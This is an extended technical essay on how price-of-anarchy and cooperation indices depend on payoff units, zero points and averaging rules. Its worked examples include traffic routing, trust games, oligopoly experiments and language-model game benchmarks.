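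*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an access road that every driver must use before choosing between two routes. The access road adds the same time to both routes, so its length does not affect anyone's choice.

In a hypothetical example, drivers choose between two routes. The first always takes 40 minutes. The second takes 40 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. In equilibrium everyone takes the second route, and the average trip is 40 minutes. The best split sends half the drivers each way and lowers the average to 30 minutes. If a quarter take the first route, the average is 32.5 minutes, which achieves three quarters of the possible saving.

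| Access road | Average at equilibrium | Average at optimum | Price of anarchy | Index when a quarter take the first route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| 20 minutes | 60 | 50 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| 200 minutes | 240 | 230 | 1.04 | 0.75 |

If the access road is long enough, selfish driving looks almost harmless when measured by the price of anarchy, even though drivers still waste the same ten minutes. Shilov and colleagues argue that a measure of the inefficiency between the two routes should not depend on where drivers started.

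Even well-known guarantees about the price of anarchy depend on where zero is set. In congestion games, players share resources that cost more to use as they get more crowded. If each resource's cost is a straight line, ax + b for x users, with neither a nor b negative, then total cost at equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the optimum. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, point out that a realistic cost can violate the condition on b. Their example is a machine that takes one second for its first task and two for each later one, because it needs a second to reset between tasks. The time for x tasks is 2x − 1, which is positive whenever anyone uses the machine, but b is −1.

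Once such costs are allowed, the ratio has no upper limit. In one game that Piliouras and colleagues construct, two players each choose A or B. If they choose the same option, each pays w + 1. If player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B, each pays w, and in the reverse case each pays 1. Both outcomes in which the players choose differently are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is w. If w is 100, adding 1,000 to every cost lowers the price of anarchy from 100 to 1,100 / 1,001, or about 1.10, but leaves the interpolation index of every outcome unchanged.

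### What does not cancel

The proof above requires the same multiplier for all players. The trust game of Tewolde and colleagues shows what happens when the multipliers differ. In equilibrium, player 1 doesn't invest, player 2 would keep any returns, and their payoffs total 8. The highest total is 20, which is reached both when the two players cooperate and when player 2 takes everything.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Score as given | Score with player 1's payoffs doubled | Score with player 2's payoffs doubled |
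|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invests | Shares | (10, 10) | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Invests | Keeps | (0, 20) | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Does not invest | Shares | (6, 2) | 0 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Does not invest | Keeps | (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling player 1's payoffs raises the equilibrium total to 8 + 4 = 12 and the total for mutual cooperation to 20 + 10 = 30. Exploitation still totals 20, because player 1's payoff there is 0, so it scores (20 − 12) / (30 − 12) = 0.44. Doubling player 2's payoffs instead makes exploitation the optimum, with a total of 40. Mutual cooperation then totals 30, and its score drops to (30 − 12) / (40 − 12) = 0.64. A score can even change sign, as in the third row.

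The best responses are the same in all of these versions. Player 2 earns more by keeping the returns whatever player 1 does, and player 1 prefers to invest only if player 2 shares. But the score for exploitation can be almost anything between −0.67 and 1. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by a factor a ≥ 1 makes the score (16 − 4a) / (6 + 6a), which reaches zero at a = 4 and approaches −0.67 as a grows.

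Multiplying one player's payoffs by a factor *a* has the same effect on the total as counting that player *a* times. A sum of payoffs therefore always contains a judgement about how much each player matters, which the analyst makes by choosing the units, often without noticing.

### What a payoff number means

The standard justification for payoff numbers is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, which starts from a player's preferences between lotteries, or gambles with known odds. If those preferences meet four conditions, each outcome can be given a number so that the player prefers whichever lottery has the higher average. The player must be able to compare any two lotteries and must rank them consistently. A preference for one lottery over another must not reverse when the odds change by a small enough amount, or when both lotteries are mixed with the same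 third one.

The theory allows many sets of numbers to represent the same preferences. Player 1 in the trust game has payoffs of 0, 4 and 10 in three of the outcomes. These numbers mean that the player is indifferent between getting 4 for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of 10 and a 60 per cent chance of 0. Payoffs of 0, 8 and 20 describe the same indifference, and so do 7, 11 and 17. Any positive affine rescaling works, and *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) stresses that each player's payoffs can be rescaled differently. Player 1's choices between gambles cannot reveal whether one of player 1's points is worth more than one of player 2's.

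This also gives a single player's index a precise meaning. If it equals 0.4, the player is indifferent between the actual outcome and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the cooperative anchor and a 60 per cent chance of the Nash anchor. This holds in any units. The group's index has no such interpretation unless the players' units are comparable.

Players' payoffs often do share a common unit. Firms' profits are all in dollars, and their sum is the amount a cartel would have available to divide. Tewolde and colleagues told each language model to maximise its own points, and their analysis treats points as everything a player cares about, so doubling one player's points would change the task as well as its description. In these cases, the sum of profits or points is a reasonable measure of how much the group earned.

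The reply doesn't show that a dollar or a point benefits every player equally. Players also can't always transfer value to each other without loss. For example, Tewolde and colleagues mention an owner who is emotionally attached to an item that would be worth less to anyone else.

There can also be more than one common unit, and the analyst then has to choose between them. In the traffic model of the 2025 paper by Shilov and colleagues, travellers spend time and pay tolls, and business travellers value their time more than leisure travellers do. Suppose a new traffic light saves a business traveller ten minutes and delays a leisure traveller by twelve. The change is a net loss of two minutes, but it becomes a net gain when the minutes are converted to money if the business traveller values a minute at more than 1.2 times what the leisure traveller does.

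### How much comparison each measure needs

Economists who study collective decisions sort assumptions about interpersonal comparability into classes, according to which changes to payoffs should make no difference. These classes describe what an analyst must assume before using a measure.

| What is comparable between players | Changes that should make no difference | Examples of scores that stay the same |
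|---|---|---|
| Units and zero points | The same multiplier and the same constant for everyone | Index on the worse-off player's payoff |
| Units only | The same multiplier for everyone, a different constant for each player | Index on total payoff |
| Neither | A different multiplier and constant for each player | Each player's own index |

A score in a lower row also stays the same under the changes in the rows above it. The ordinary price of anarchy does not fit anywhere in the table, because even adding the same constant to every player's payoffs changes it. The worse-off player's payoff requires comparable zero points, because adding a constant to one player's payoffs can change who is worse off.

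When neither units nor zero points are comparable, Shilov and colleagues replace the sum with a product. They subtract each player's payoff at a chosen baseline outcome to get a surplus, then multiply the surpluses to get the Nash welfare. Their version of the price of anarchy is the highest Nash welfare divided by the Nash welfare of the worst equilibrium. If a change of units multiplies player 1's payoffs by a₁ and player 2's by a₂, it multiplies every product by a₁a₂, which cancels in the ratio. Any constant added to a player's payoffs cancels when the baseline is subtracted.

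In their example, tripling one player's payoffs changes the ordinary price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8 but leaves the Nash-welfare ratio at 9/4. A prisoner's dilemma with a baseline of zero reproduces these figures if each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Product | Payoffs with player 1's tripled | Total | Product |
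|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (3, 3) | 6 | 9 | (9, 3) | 12 | 27 |
| Only player 1 defects | (4, 1) | 5 | 4 | (12, 1) | 13 | 12 |
| Only player 2 defects | (1, 4) | 5 | 4 | (3, 4) | 7 | 12 |
| Both defect | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | (6, 2) | 8 | 12 |

The tripling makes player 1's lone defection the optimum when outcomes are scored by their totals, but mutual cooperation remains the optimum when they are scored by their products. The ratio of the products also stays the same, since 27/12 equals 9/4. In their general definition, Shilov and colleagues raise each player's surplus to an exponent that reflects the player's importance, and the exponents add up to 1. With exponents of one half, the ratio is the square root of 9/4, or 1.5, which tripling doesn't change either.

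The same substitution works for the interpolation index. If W, N and O are products of surpluses, a change in either player's units multiplies all three by the same factor and doesn't change the index. But surpluses have to be measured from a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter a great deal. In the resource-sharing games that Shilov and colleagues have in mind, the natural baseline is getting nothing, which is worse for every player than any other outcome. The trust game has no outcome that is worst for both players, because player 1 does worst when exploited and player 2 does worst when sharing without an investment. The analyst therefore has to take a baseline from outside the game.

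| Baseline for both players | Product if both cooperate | Product if player 2 exploits player 1 | Product at equilibrium | Index for exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 121 | 21 | 25 | −0.04 |
| −10 | 400 | 300 | 196 | 0.51 |
| −100 | 12,100 | 12,000 | 10,816 | 0.92 |

Lowering the baseline raises exploitation's score from slightly below that of equilibrium to nearly that of mutual cooperation. If the baseline is −B for both players, the product of payoffs x and y measured from it is B² + B(x + y) + xy. When B is large, differences in x + y outweigh differences in xy, and the product index approaches the index on total payoff, where exploitation scored 1. Placing both baselines 100 points down therefore amounts to comparing one player's points with the other's, which the product was meant to avoid. The equilibrium can't serve as the baseline in the ratio because its own product would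 then be zero.

The 2025 traffic paper by Shilov and colleagues uses each traveller's reservation cost, the cost at which they would give up the trip, as the baseline. In the two-route example without an access road, a reservation cost of 60 minutes gives average surpluses of 20 minutes at equilibrium and 30 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.5. A reservation cost of 240 minutes gives surpluses of 200 and 210, a ratio of 1.05. The paper concentrates on travellers without convenient alternatives, whose reservation costs are high, so its utilitarian ratios will tend to be close to 1. Adding an access road leaves the ratio unchanged only if travellers' reservation costs rise by the time the road adds to the trip.

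The choice of class can reverse a practical conclusion. In a small example with two travellers, Shilov and colleagues compare no toll with a toll of 4 on a congestible road. The toll raises the price of anarchy from 1.055 to 1.086 when welfare is the sum of the travellers' surpluses, lowers it from 1.134 to 1.057 when welfare is their product, and leaves it at 1.143 when welfare is the surplus of the worse-off traveller. They then simulate 14,178 trips on a simplified map of Zurich, where raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometre improves efficiency considerably on the sum but not on the other two measures. Tolls count as a cost to travellers here, so each toll has its own optimum, and a lower price of anarchy does not necessarily mean that travellers are better off.

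When outcomes vary, an index based on the product of surpluses also depends on whether we average or multiply first. Suppose two players in the standard dilemma take turns defecting, and the baseline is −1. Their surpluses are 4 and 1 in one round and 1 and 4 in the next, so the product is 4 in every round, the same as for mutual defection, and averaging the products gives an index of 0. Each player's average surplus is 2.5, so multiplying the averages gives a product of 6.25 and an index of (6.25 − 4) / (9 − 4) = 0.45. Shilov and colleagues average first and acknowledge that the choice is substantive.

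### The same incentives with different welfare

Constants that depend on what other players do are harder to deal with. If we subtract some amount from each player's payoff in the standard prisoner's dilemma whenever the other player cooperates, defecting still gains exactly one point in every case, because a player's own action doesn't affect the deduction.

| Deduction | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Outcome with the highest total | Gap |
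|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | Mutual cooperation | 2 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | All outcomes tie | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Mutual defection | 0 |

With a deduction of 1 the dilemma becomes a constant-sum game, and with a deduction of 2 self-interest leads to the best possible result. The index is undefined in both cases. Smaller deductions can also change scores. In the version of the dilemma where a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of 3, a lone defection scores 0.25 with no deduction, 0 with a deduction of 0.5 and −0.5 with a deduction of 0.75.

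Piliouras and colleagues call such games strategically equivalent. All the games in the table have the same equilibria, and players who learn by the replicator dynamic, in which actions that earn more than average become more common, would follow the same path in each. Someone who watched the players without seeing their payoffs could not tell which game they were playing. Piliouras and colleagues offer two interpretations. If the payoffs are accurate measurements, efficiency really differs between the games, and no general guarantee covers them all. Otherwise, the ratio is an artefact of which equivalent game the analyst happened to write down. They regard the second interpretation as more fundamental and conclude that the price of anarchy has no inherent game-theoretic meaning. Their argument about ratios applies equally to the interpolation index.

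The conclusion seems too strong for an index meant to measure welfare. In the standard dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. A deduction of 2 cancels the other player's gain. Cooperation then leaves the cooperator worse off and helps nobody, so the group does best when nobody cooperates. A score that ignored the deduction would miss the reason for wanting cooperation. Similarly, a factory may have the same incentives to pollute a river whether or not anyone lives downstream, but the harm depends on whether anyone does.

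Doubling one player's payoffs leaves each player's ranking of the outcomes intact, so it can be just another description of the same preferences. The deduction of 2 changes the rankings, because both players now prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, where before they preferred the reverse. The trust game is therefore a more serious objection to summed payoffs than strategic equivalence is.

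Strategic equivalence means that an analyst can't obtain an index by inferring payoffs from the players' behaviour in the game. That behaviour reveals only the differences that guide each player's own choices. It is consistent with any deduction of this kind from the payoffs, so the analyst can't determine the gap, or even which outcome is the optimum. The effects on other players have to be measured directly, for example from profits or travel times, or written into the rules of the experiment.

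### Combining the players' own indices

Each player's own index does not depend on that player's units or zero point, so an analyst could score the players separately and then combine the scores. This works only if the anchors are particular outcomes chosen in advance. If the upper anchor is whichever outcome has the highest total, doubling player 2's payoffs in the trust game moves that anchor from mutual cooperation to exploitation. Player 1's gap would then be 0 − 4 = −4, and player 1's score for mutual cooperation would be (10 − 4) / −4 = −1.5.

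The group's index weights each player's score by that player's gap, which is measured in payoff units, so the index depends on those units. In the trust game, doubling player 1's payoffs changes the weights from 6 and 6 to 12 and 6. The players' scores for exploitation remain −0.67 and 2.67, but their weighted average drops from 1 to 0.44.

Eschenbaum and colleagues write that their collusion index equals the average of the two firms' profit gains by definition, but the equality depends on their market. They vary production costs between 1 and 1.7 but raise product quality by the same amount, so every firm has the same Nash profit, the same profit at the joint optimum, and the same gap between the two. The average profit gain in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) likewise uses a single Nash profit and a single monopoly profit per firm, which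 is harmless when the firms are identical.

A score can behave strangely when a firm earns less under cooperation than at the Nash equilibrium. In *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025), Q-learning programs choose quantities for two firms with unequal costs. In one of the markets, the price is 91 minus total output, and the firms' unit costs are 16 and 22. At the Nash equilibrium, the low-cost firm earns 729 and the high-cost firm 441. Joint profit is highest when the high-cost firm shuts down and the other earns 1,406.25. The gap between cooperative and Nash profit is therefore 677.25 for the low-cost firm and −441 for the high-cost firm, so the high-cost firm's own score falls whenever its profit rises.

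Using one average benchmark for both firms doesn't help. The average Nash profit is 585 and the average profit at the joint optimum is about 703, so two firms playing the exact Nash equilibrium would get individual scores of 1.22 and −1.22.

The table shows four outcomes of this market, each scored in four ways. In the second outcome the firms produce 22 and 16 units, and in the third they produce 16.5 and 19.5.

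| Outcome | Profits (low-cost, high-cost) | Index on total profit | Mean of own indices | Mean, with each firm's own monopoly profit as 1 | Index on the lowest profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | (729, 441) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both firms cut output | (814, 496) | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Equal profits | (643.5, 643.5) | 0.50 | −0.29 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| High-cost firm shuts down | (1,406.25, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | −1.68 |

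In the second row, both firms earn about 12 per cent more than at Nash, yet the low-cost firm scores 0.126 on its own index and the high-cost firm −0.125, so the plain mean is almost zero. The index on total profit is more sensible here, and an analyst can use it because both firms measure profit in the same currency.

Its upper anchor is still questionable. A firm has no reason to shut down unless the other pays it to, and these programs could not make payments. Martin and colleagues found that the programs kept both firms in business, with profits on or near the Pareto frontier. "Equal relative gains", a rule under which both firms' profits exceed their Nash profits by the same percentage, best described the split. Changing a firm's units doesn't affect its percentage gain, but changing its zero point does, so including or leaving out fixed costs would change what counts as an equal gain.

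Another possible upper anchor, taken from the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining rule, is the most each firm could earn as a monopolist, which is 1,406.25 for the low-cost firm and 1,190.25 for the high-cost firm. The rule picks the point on the frontier where both firms have the same normalised gain, so in effect it requires their interpolation indices to be equal. With these anchors both gaps are positive, so a firm's score rises with its profit. But the firms can't both be monopolists, so no outcome scores 1 for both, and even the joint optimum averages only 0.21.

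### Power means and minimum scores

The square-root rule that Friedrich and colleagues use in place of a plain mean belongs to a family called power means:

combined score = [(I₁^γ + I₂^γ + … ) / n]^(1/γ),

where n is the number of players. An exponent γ of 1 gives the plain mean, 0.5 gives the square-root rule, and as γ approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean. The table applies the square-root rule to the trust game, with mutual cooperation as the upper anchor.

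| Payoffs | Own indices | Plain mean | Power mean with exponent 0.5 | Lowest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 20) | −0.67 and 2.67 | 1 | 0.17 | −0.67 |
| (6, 2) | 0.33 and −0.33 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| (4, 4) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling either player's payoffs leaves every number in the last four columns unchanged. The power mean lowers the score for exploitation from 1 to 0.17, and taking the lowest index makes it clearly negative. These rules penalise unequal indices, but players with equal indices can still have very unequal gains, because an index doesn't depend on the size of a player's stakes.

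Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, take the minimum over profits instead of over indices. Their collusion index is

(lowest profit of any firm − lowest Nash profit) / (average profit at the joint optimum − lowest Nash profit).

The choice fits Wang and Wu's theory. In their learning process, firms test their beliefs about their rivals and sometimes try new ones, and firms with high profits experiment less. The firm with the lowest profit is therefore the most likely to upset the current arrangement, so in the long run play settles on near-equilibria that make the lowest profit as high as possible. Wang and Wu prove that suitable learning settings give a positive index in every long-run outcome if firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough. If the firms are identical, the index can be made arbitrarily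 close to 1.

The same index can be misleading when the firms are unequal, as the last column of the table for the two-firm market shows. The joint optimum scores −1.68 because one firm earns nothing. The highest possible score, about 0.77, occurs when profits are equal, but the low-cost firm then earns 643.5, less than its Nash profit of 729. The index requires comparable zero points as well as comparable units, because a fixed cost charged to one firm could change which firm has the lowest profit, and therefore the score. The lowest of the firms' own indices requires neither comparison, but it is just as hard to interpret in this market because the high-cost firm's gap is negative.

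Wang and Wu's learning process also shows that a change of payoff units can change where learning programs end up, even if it leaves best responses the same. How often a firm experiments depends on its profit, after a transformation that the designer of its software can choose. Giving one firm lower transformed values makes it experiment more and can move the market towards equilibria where it earns more. Piliouras and colleagues make a similar point about the replicator dynamic, where giving players' payoffs different multipliers leaves the equilibria the same but can change the paths of play.

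When players have unequal gaps, it is safest to publish each player's payoffs at both anchors alongside the group score, so that readers who object to the weights can substitute their own.

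## Averaging scores across different games

A study that tests agents in several games usually reports one number per agent. Averaging the indices gives payoffs unequal weight across games, even though every index puts equilibrium at 0 and the optimum at 1. Each index divides by the gap between those two payoffs in its own game, so a point of payoff moves the average more when the gap is smaller, and this can determine which agent scores higher.

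### What a plain average weights

Suppose an agent plays K games, and in game k it gains Wₖ − Nₖ over equilibrium out of a gap of gₖ. The mean of ratios is

M = [(W₁ − N₁)/g₁ + (W₂ − N₂)/g₂ + …] / K.

One extra point of payoff in game k raises M by 1/(K × gₖ), so a point counts for more when the gap gₖ is smaller. In the four games that Tewolde and colleagues used, the gap per player is 6 in the trust game, 3 in the traveler's dilemma, 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.5 in the public goods game. An extra point therefore raises a model's average by about 0.04 in the trust game and by 0.5 in the public goods game, twelve times as much.

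The pooled ratio adds up the gains and the gaps before dividing:

P = [(W₁ − N₁) + (W₂ − N₂) + …] / (g₁ + g₂ + …).

Here a point counts the same in every game. P is also an average of the indices, but each game's weight is proportional to its gap. The trust game gets 57 per cent of the weight and the public goods game less than 5 per cent.

The difference between the two averages has a simple form:

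P = M + (covariance of gaps and indices across games) / (average gap).

The pooled ratio and the mean score are equal if an agent's scores are unrelated to the size of the gaps between the Nash and cooperative payoffs. If the agent scores higher in games with larger gaps, the pooled ratio is higher than the mean.

### Two agents that change places

Game A has a gap of 10 and game B a gap of 0.1.

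| Agent | Gain in A | Gain in B | Index in A | Index in B | Mean of ratios | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.78 |
| Y | 2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

X gained 7.9 points in total and Y gained 2.05, yet Y has the higher mean index score. This is because Y's lead of 0.15 points in game B becomes 1.5 on the index, while X's lead of 6 points in game A becomes 0.6.

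The same thing happens in the results of Tewolde and colleagues. The table shows three ways of combining the average payoffs they report for play under contracts in the four games.

| Model | Mean of ratios | Pooled ratio | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-B | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Gemini-R | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-30B | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Claude | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
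| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Qwen-30B scores well above Claude on the mean but well below it on the pooled ratio, which moves Claude from fifth place to third. The public goods game causes this reversal. Qwen-30B earned 1.78 points in that game and Claude earned 0.85, a difference of 0.93 points that becomes 1.86 on the index. Claude earned 2.7 points more than Qwen-30B in the trust game and 1.1 more in the traveler's dilemma.

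Dividing by a small gap between the Nash and cooperative scores magnifies noise as well as gains. Claude's margin of error in the public goods game is 0.62 points. If the margins in the four games are independent, they combine to about 0.31 for Claude's mean of ratios but only 0.07 for its pooled ratio. Qwen-30B's lead of 0.22 on the mean could therefore easily be due to chance.

Tewolde and colleagues print a margin of 0.289 beside Claude's average. This equals the standard error of Claude's four game scores, so it reflects how much Claude's scores varied from game to game, not how precisely each score was measured.

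### When points can be added

The pooled ratio is the natural choice if all payoffs are in one currency and the games resemble the decisions an agent will face. A firm choosing between X and Y for games A and B, with payoffs in thousands of dollars, would want X and have little reason to care that Y did better in a game worth a hundred dollars.

Most test suites have no such currency. The designers of the public goods game could have let each player contribute 5 points instead of 1, which would have multiplied every payoff by five without changing the dilemma. If the models had played the same way, Claude's pooled ratio would have dropped from 0.77 to 0.60 and Qwen-30B's would have risen from 0.48 to 0.65, but their means of ratios would not have changed. Rescaling payoffs can change the pooled ratio unless every game is rescaled by the same factor, whereas the mean of ratios stays the same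 even if the factor differs between games.

Experiments from different laboratories show that pooling scores can go badly wrong. Suetens and Potters report profit indices for sellers who chose quantities and knew, or could mostly work out, each other's profits. Each laboratory paid its subjects in its own experimental currency.

| Experiment | Profit gap per firm | Average profit index |
|---|---|---|
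| Fouraker and Siegel, two sellers | 2 | −1.37 |
| Fouraker and Siegel, three sellers | 3 | −0.78 |
| Huck, Normann and Oechssler | 1,850 | −0.63 |
| Davis | 768 | −1.48 |
| Altavilla, Luini and Sbriglia, identical products | 16 | −3.38 |
| Altavilla, Luini and Sbriglia, differentiated products | 5.8 | −8.60 |

The pooled ratio is −0.91, but two experiments that happened to use large numbers carry 99 per cent of its weight. The mean of ratios is −2.71, and more than half of that comes from the last row. In that market, firms earn 138.2 each at the Nash equilibrium and 144 at the joint optimum, so full collusion would raise profits by only 4 per cent. The score for the same markets is −1.88 when calculated from prices instead of profits.

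The pooled ratio has no sensible interpretation here, and few readers would guess what the mean measures. An analyst could instead choose explicit weights, such as how often an agent is likely to encounter each kind of game.

Both averages are also regression estimates. Suppose an agent captures the same share r of the gap in every game, so that gain = r × gap + noise. Ordinary least squares, with the line forced through zero, estimates r as the sum of gap × gain divided by the sum of squared gaps. Dividing each squared error by the gap before adding gives the pooled ratio instead, and dividing it by the squared gap gives the mean of ratios.

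The mean is therefore the efficient estimate if the noise in payoffs has a standard deviation proportional to the gap. If the noise is equally large in every game, ordinary least squares is better. It gives even more weight to games with large gaps than the pooled ratio does, and scores Claude at 0.81 and Qwen-30B at 0.40. But this argument assumes that r is the same in every game, which the contract results make hard to believe. If r varies, the weights determine which games the average describes.

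### Equal scores, unequal temptations

Even with agreed weights, a score of 0.5 in two games need not mean that the players were equally cooperative. One difference is how much a player gives up by cooperating. The Friedman index, named after the economist James Friedman, compares the reward for cooperation with the temptation to defect:

F = (C − N) / (D − C).

In this formula, C is a player's payoff when everyone cooperates, N is the payoff at the Nash equilibrium, and D is the payoff from the most profitable defection while the others still cooperate. The numerator is the player's gap. Like a player's own interpolation index, F doesn't depend on that player's units or zero point.

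The formula comes from repeated games. A defector gains D − C once and then loses C − N in every later round if the others respond by playing the Nash equilibrium for ever. If δ is again the chance of another round, the expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), so cooperation pays when

(C − N) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ D − C, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 / (1 + F).

A higher Friedman index means cooperation can survive with a smaller chance of another round. The table gives the index for the games of Tewolde and colleagues, next to the group's score when the same players met repeatedly.

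| Game | Gap | Gain from defecting | Friedman index | Smallest δ | Group score with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Public goods game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Trust game, player 2 | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The chance of another round was 0.8, high enough to support cooperation in all four games. But the scores don't follow the Friedman index. According to the index, cooperation should be easiest in the traveler's dilemma, which has almost the lowest score, and hardest in the trust game, which has the highest.

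The trust game's score is partly an artefact of the game's payoffs. The total payoff is the same whatever player 2 does with an investment, so the group's score is just the share of rounds in which player 1 invests. Player 1 also has no incentive to withhold investment as long as player 2 shares.

The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game have the same Friedman index but very different scores. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models do well in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or appears often in their training text. The public goods game has three players instead of two, and several models defected in its first round even though they would meet the same partners again.

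Human results are mixed too. In the experiments that Suetens and Potters compared, the Friedman index was usually higher for sellers who chose quantities than for sellers who chose prices, yet the price-setters colluded more. Fiala and Suetens found the expected relationship in the 46 market treatments for which they could compute the index. With their other variables held constant, a Friedman index higher by 1 was associated with a degree of collusion higher by about 0.31. The Friedman index is worth reporting because it describes the incentives, but dividing a score by it would not measure cooperativeness.

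Games with the same temptation to defect can differ in how risky it is to cooperate. In the stag hunt, a player earns less by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating, so the Friedman index has a negative denominator and no useful meaning, but trusting the other hunter is still risky.

### Two zero points and the number of sellers

The largest attempts to average such scores come from research on markets. In his 2007 meta-analysis, Engel used a second scale alongside the Nash-based index. The second scale has the same upper anchor but puts 0 at the Walrasian equilibrium, the price and quantity at which supply would equal demand if no seller could influence the price.

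The choice of scale can change the sign of a result. *Tacit Collusion* (Engel, 2015) gives an example from a market with three sellers, in which total output is 60 at the Walrasian equilibrium, 45 at the Nash equilibrium and 30 at the joint optimum. The groups of sellers produced 48.1 on average, which is 0.40 on the Walrasian scale but (48.1 − 45) / (30 − 45) = −0.21 on the Nash scale. They produced less than sellers would in a perfectly competitive market, but more than self-interested sellers would at the Nash equilibrium.

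Engel's later study covers 657 treatments from 140 publications, weighted by their number of independent observations. The average is 49 per cent on the Walrasian scale. He could calculate the Nash index for only 600 of the treatments, and it has a mean of −13.7 per cent and a median of +3.0 per cent. The mean alone would suggest that sellers compete harder than the Nash equilibrium predicts, while the median alone would suggest that they compete less hard. The likely cause is a long tail of very negative scores, which pulls down the mean but barely affects the median.

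The Walrasian scale has fewer extreme values because the Walrasian equilibrium usually lies further from the joint optimum than the Nash equilibrium does. Walrasian scores run from −96 to 136 per cent, while Engel had to cap the graph of Nash scores at plus and minus 150 per cent to keep it readable. But the Walrasian scale makes markets of different sizes harder to compare. If n sellers choose quantities of an identical product, with linear demand and constant unit costs, the Nash equilibrium has a score of 2/(n + 1), which is 67 per cent for two sellers, 50 for three and 40 for four. Engel's averages fall similarly, from 56 per cent with two sellers to 44 with three and 30 with four. His sample includes other kinds of market, but some of this decline would appear even if every group played the Nash equilibrium.

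The incentives also change with the number of sellers. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, tested whether this explains why small groups collude more. In their standard market, the Friedman index was 0.89 with two sellers and 0.64 with four. The profit gap was 32 points per firm with two sellers and 144 with four, so a profit index would have counted each point 4.5 times as heavily in the smaller market.

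They then designed markets with two, three and four sellers, all with a Friedman index of 0.64. Each seller's output and profit at the Nash equilibrium, the joint optimum and the Walrasian equilibrium also stayed the same as the number of sellers changed. To do this, they adjusted how strongly each rival's output affected a seller's price, so that profit depended on the rivals' average output rather than their total. Subjects played 20 rounds with the same partners.

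In the standard markets, fewer sellers meant more collusion, as in earlier studies. In the redesigned markets, the number of sellers had no effect on average output or profit. Choices varied more in small groups, so more of them counted as collusive and more as competitive. The extra collusion in small standard markets seems to come from the payoffs, but researchers who compared only standard markets would have attributed it to group size.

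### Room below equilibrium

Fiala and Suetens limited their meta-study to games with symmetric players and a unique equilibrium that is Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other outcome is better for everyone. A unique equilibrium leaves only one possible Nash anchor, Pareto dominance guarantees a positive gap between Nash and cooperation, and symmetry avoids the problem of weighting players with unequal gaps. These rules exclude stag hunts and constant-sum games but set no minimum for the gap.

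The 50 oligopoly treatments, scored on prices or quantities, have a mean of −0.15, a standard deviation of 0.50 and a range from −2.40 to 0.90. Removing the lowest-scoring treatment would raise the mean to about −0.10, so that treatment alone accounts for about a third of the mean's distance below zero.

For public goods experiments, Fiala and Suetens used the share of their endowment that players contributed, which averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.74. In these games that share is itself the interpolation index, as it was in the language models' public goods game. Players cannot go below the equilibrium contribution, which is zero, whereas sellers can compete harder than the Nash equilibrium requires, up to the limits of the experiment.

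Players who choose at random have no attitude to cooperation, so they show the effect of that room most clearly. The table scores their average choice in a public goods game and in the markets of Hanaki and Masiliūnas.

| Game | Allowed choices | Nash | Cooperative | Average random choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, share contributed | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard market, two sellers | 0 to 50 | 26.67 | 20 | 25 | 0.25 |
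| Standard market, four sellers | 0 to 50 | 16 | 10 | 25 | −1.5 |
| Redesigned market | 8 to 24 | 16 | 10 | 16 | 0 |

Random players look fairly cooperative in the first game and very competitive in the third. A confused group's score will move towards these values, so a score of 0.4 in a public goods game is weaker evidence of cooperation than the same score in a market with four sellers. Reporting the score of random play next to the results would help readers see this.

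Fiala and Suetens sensibly analysed the two kinds of experiment separately. They found that showing players each other's individual earnings reduces cooperation in both. With all control variables included, it lowers the share contributed by 0.12 and the degree of collusion by 0.64. Relative to how much scores vary between treatments, the two effects are fairly close, at 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations, although the second raw figure is about five times the first.

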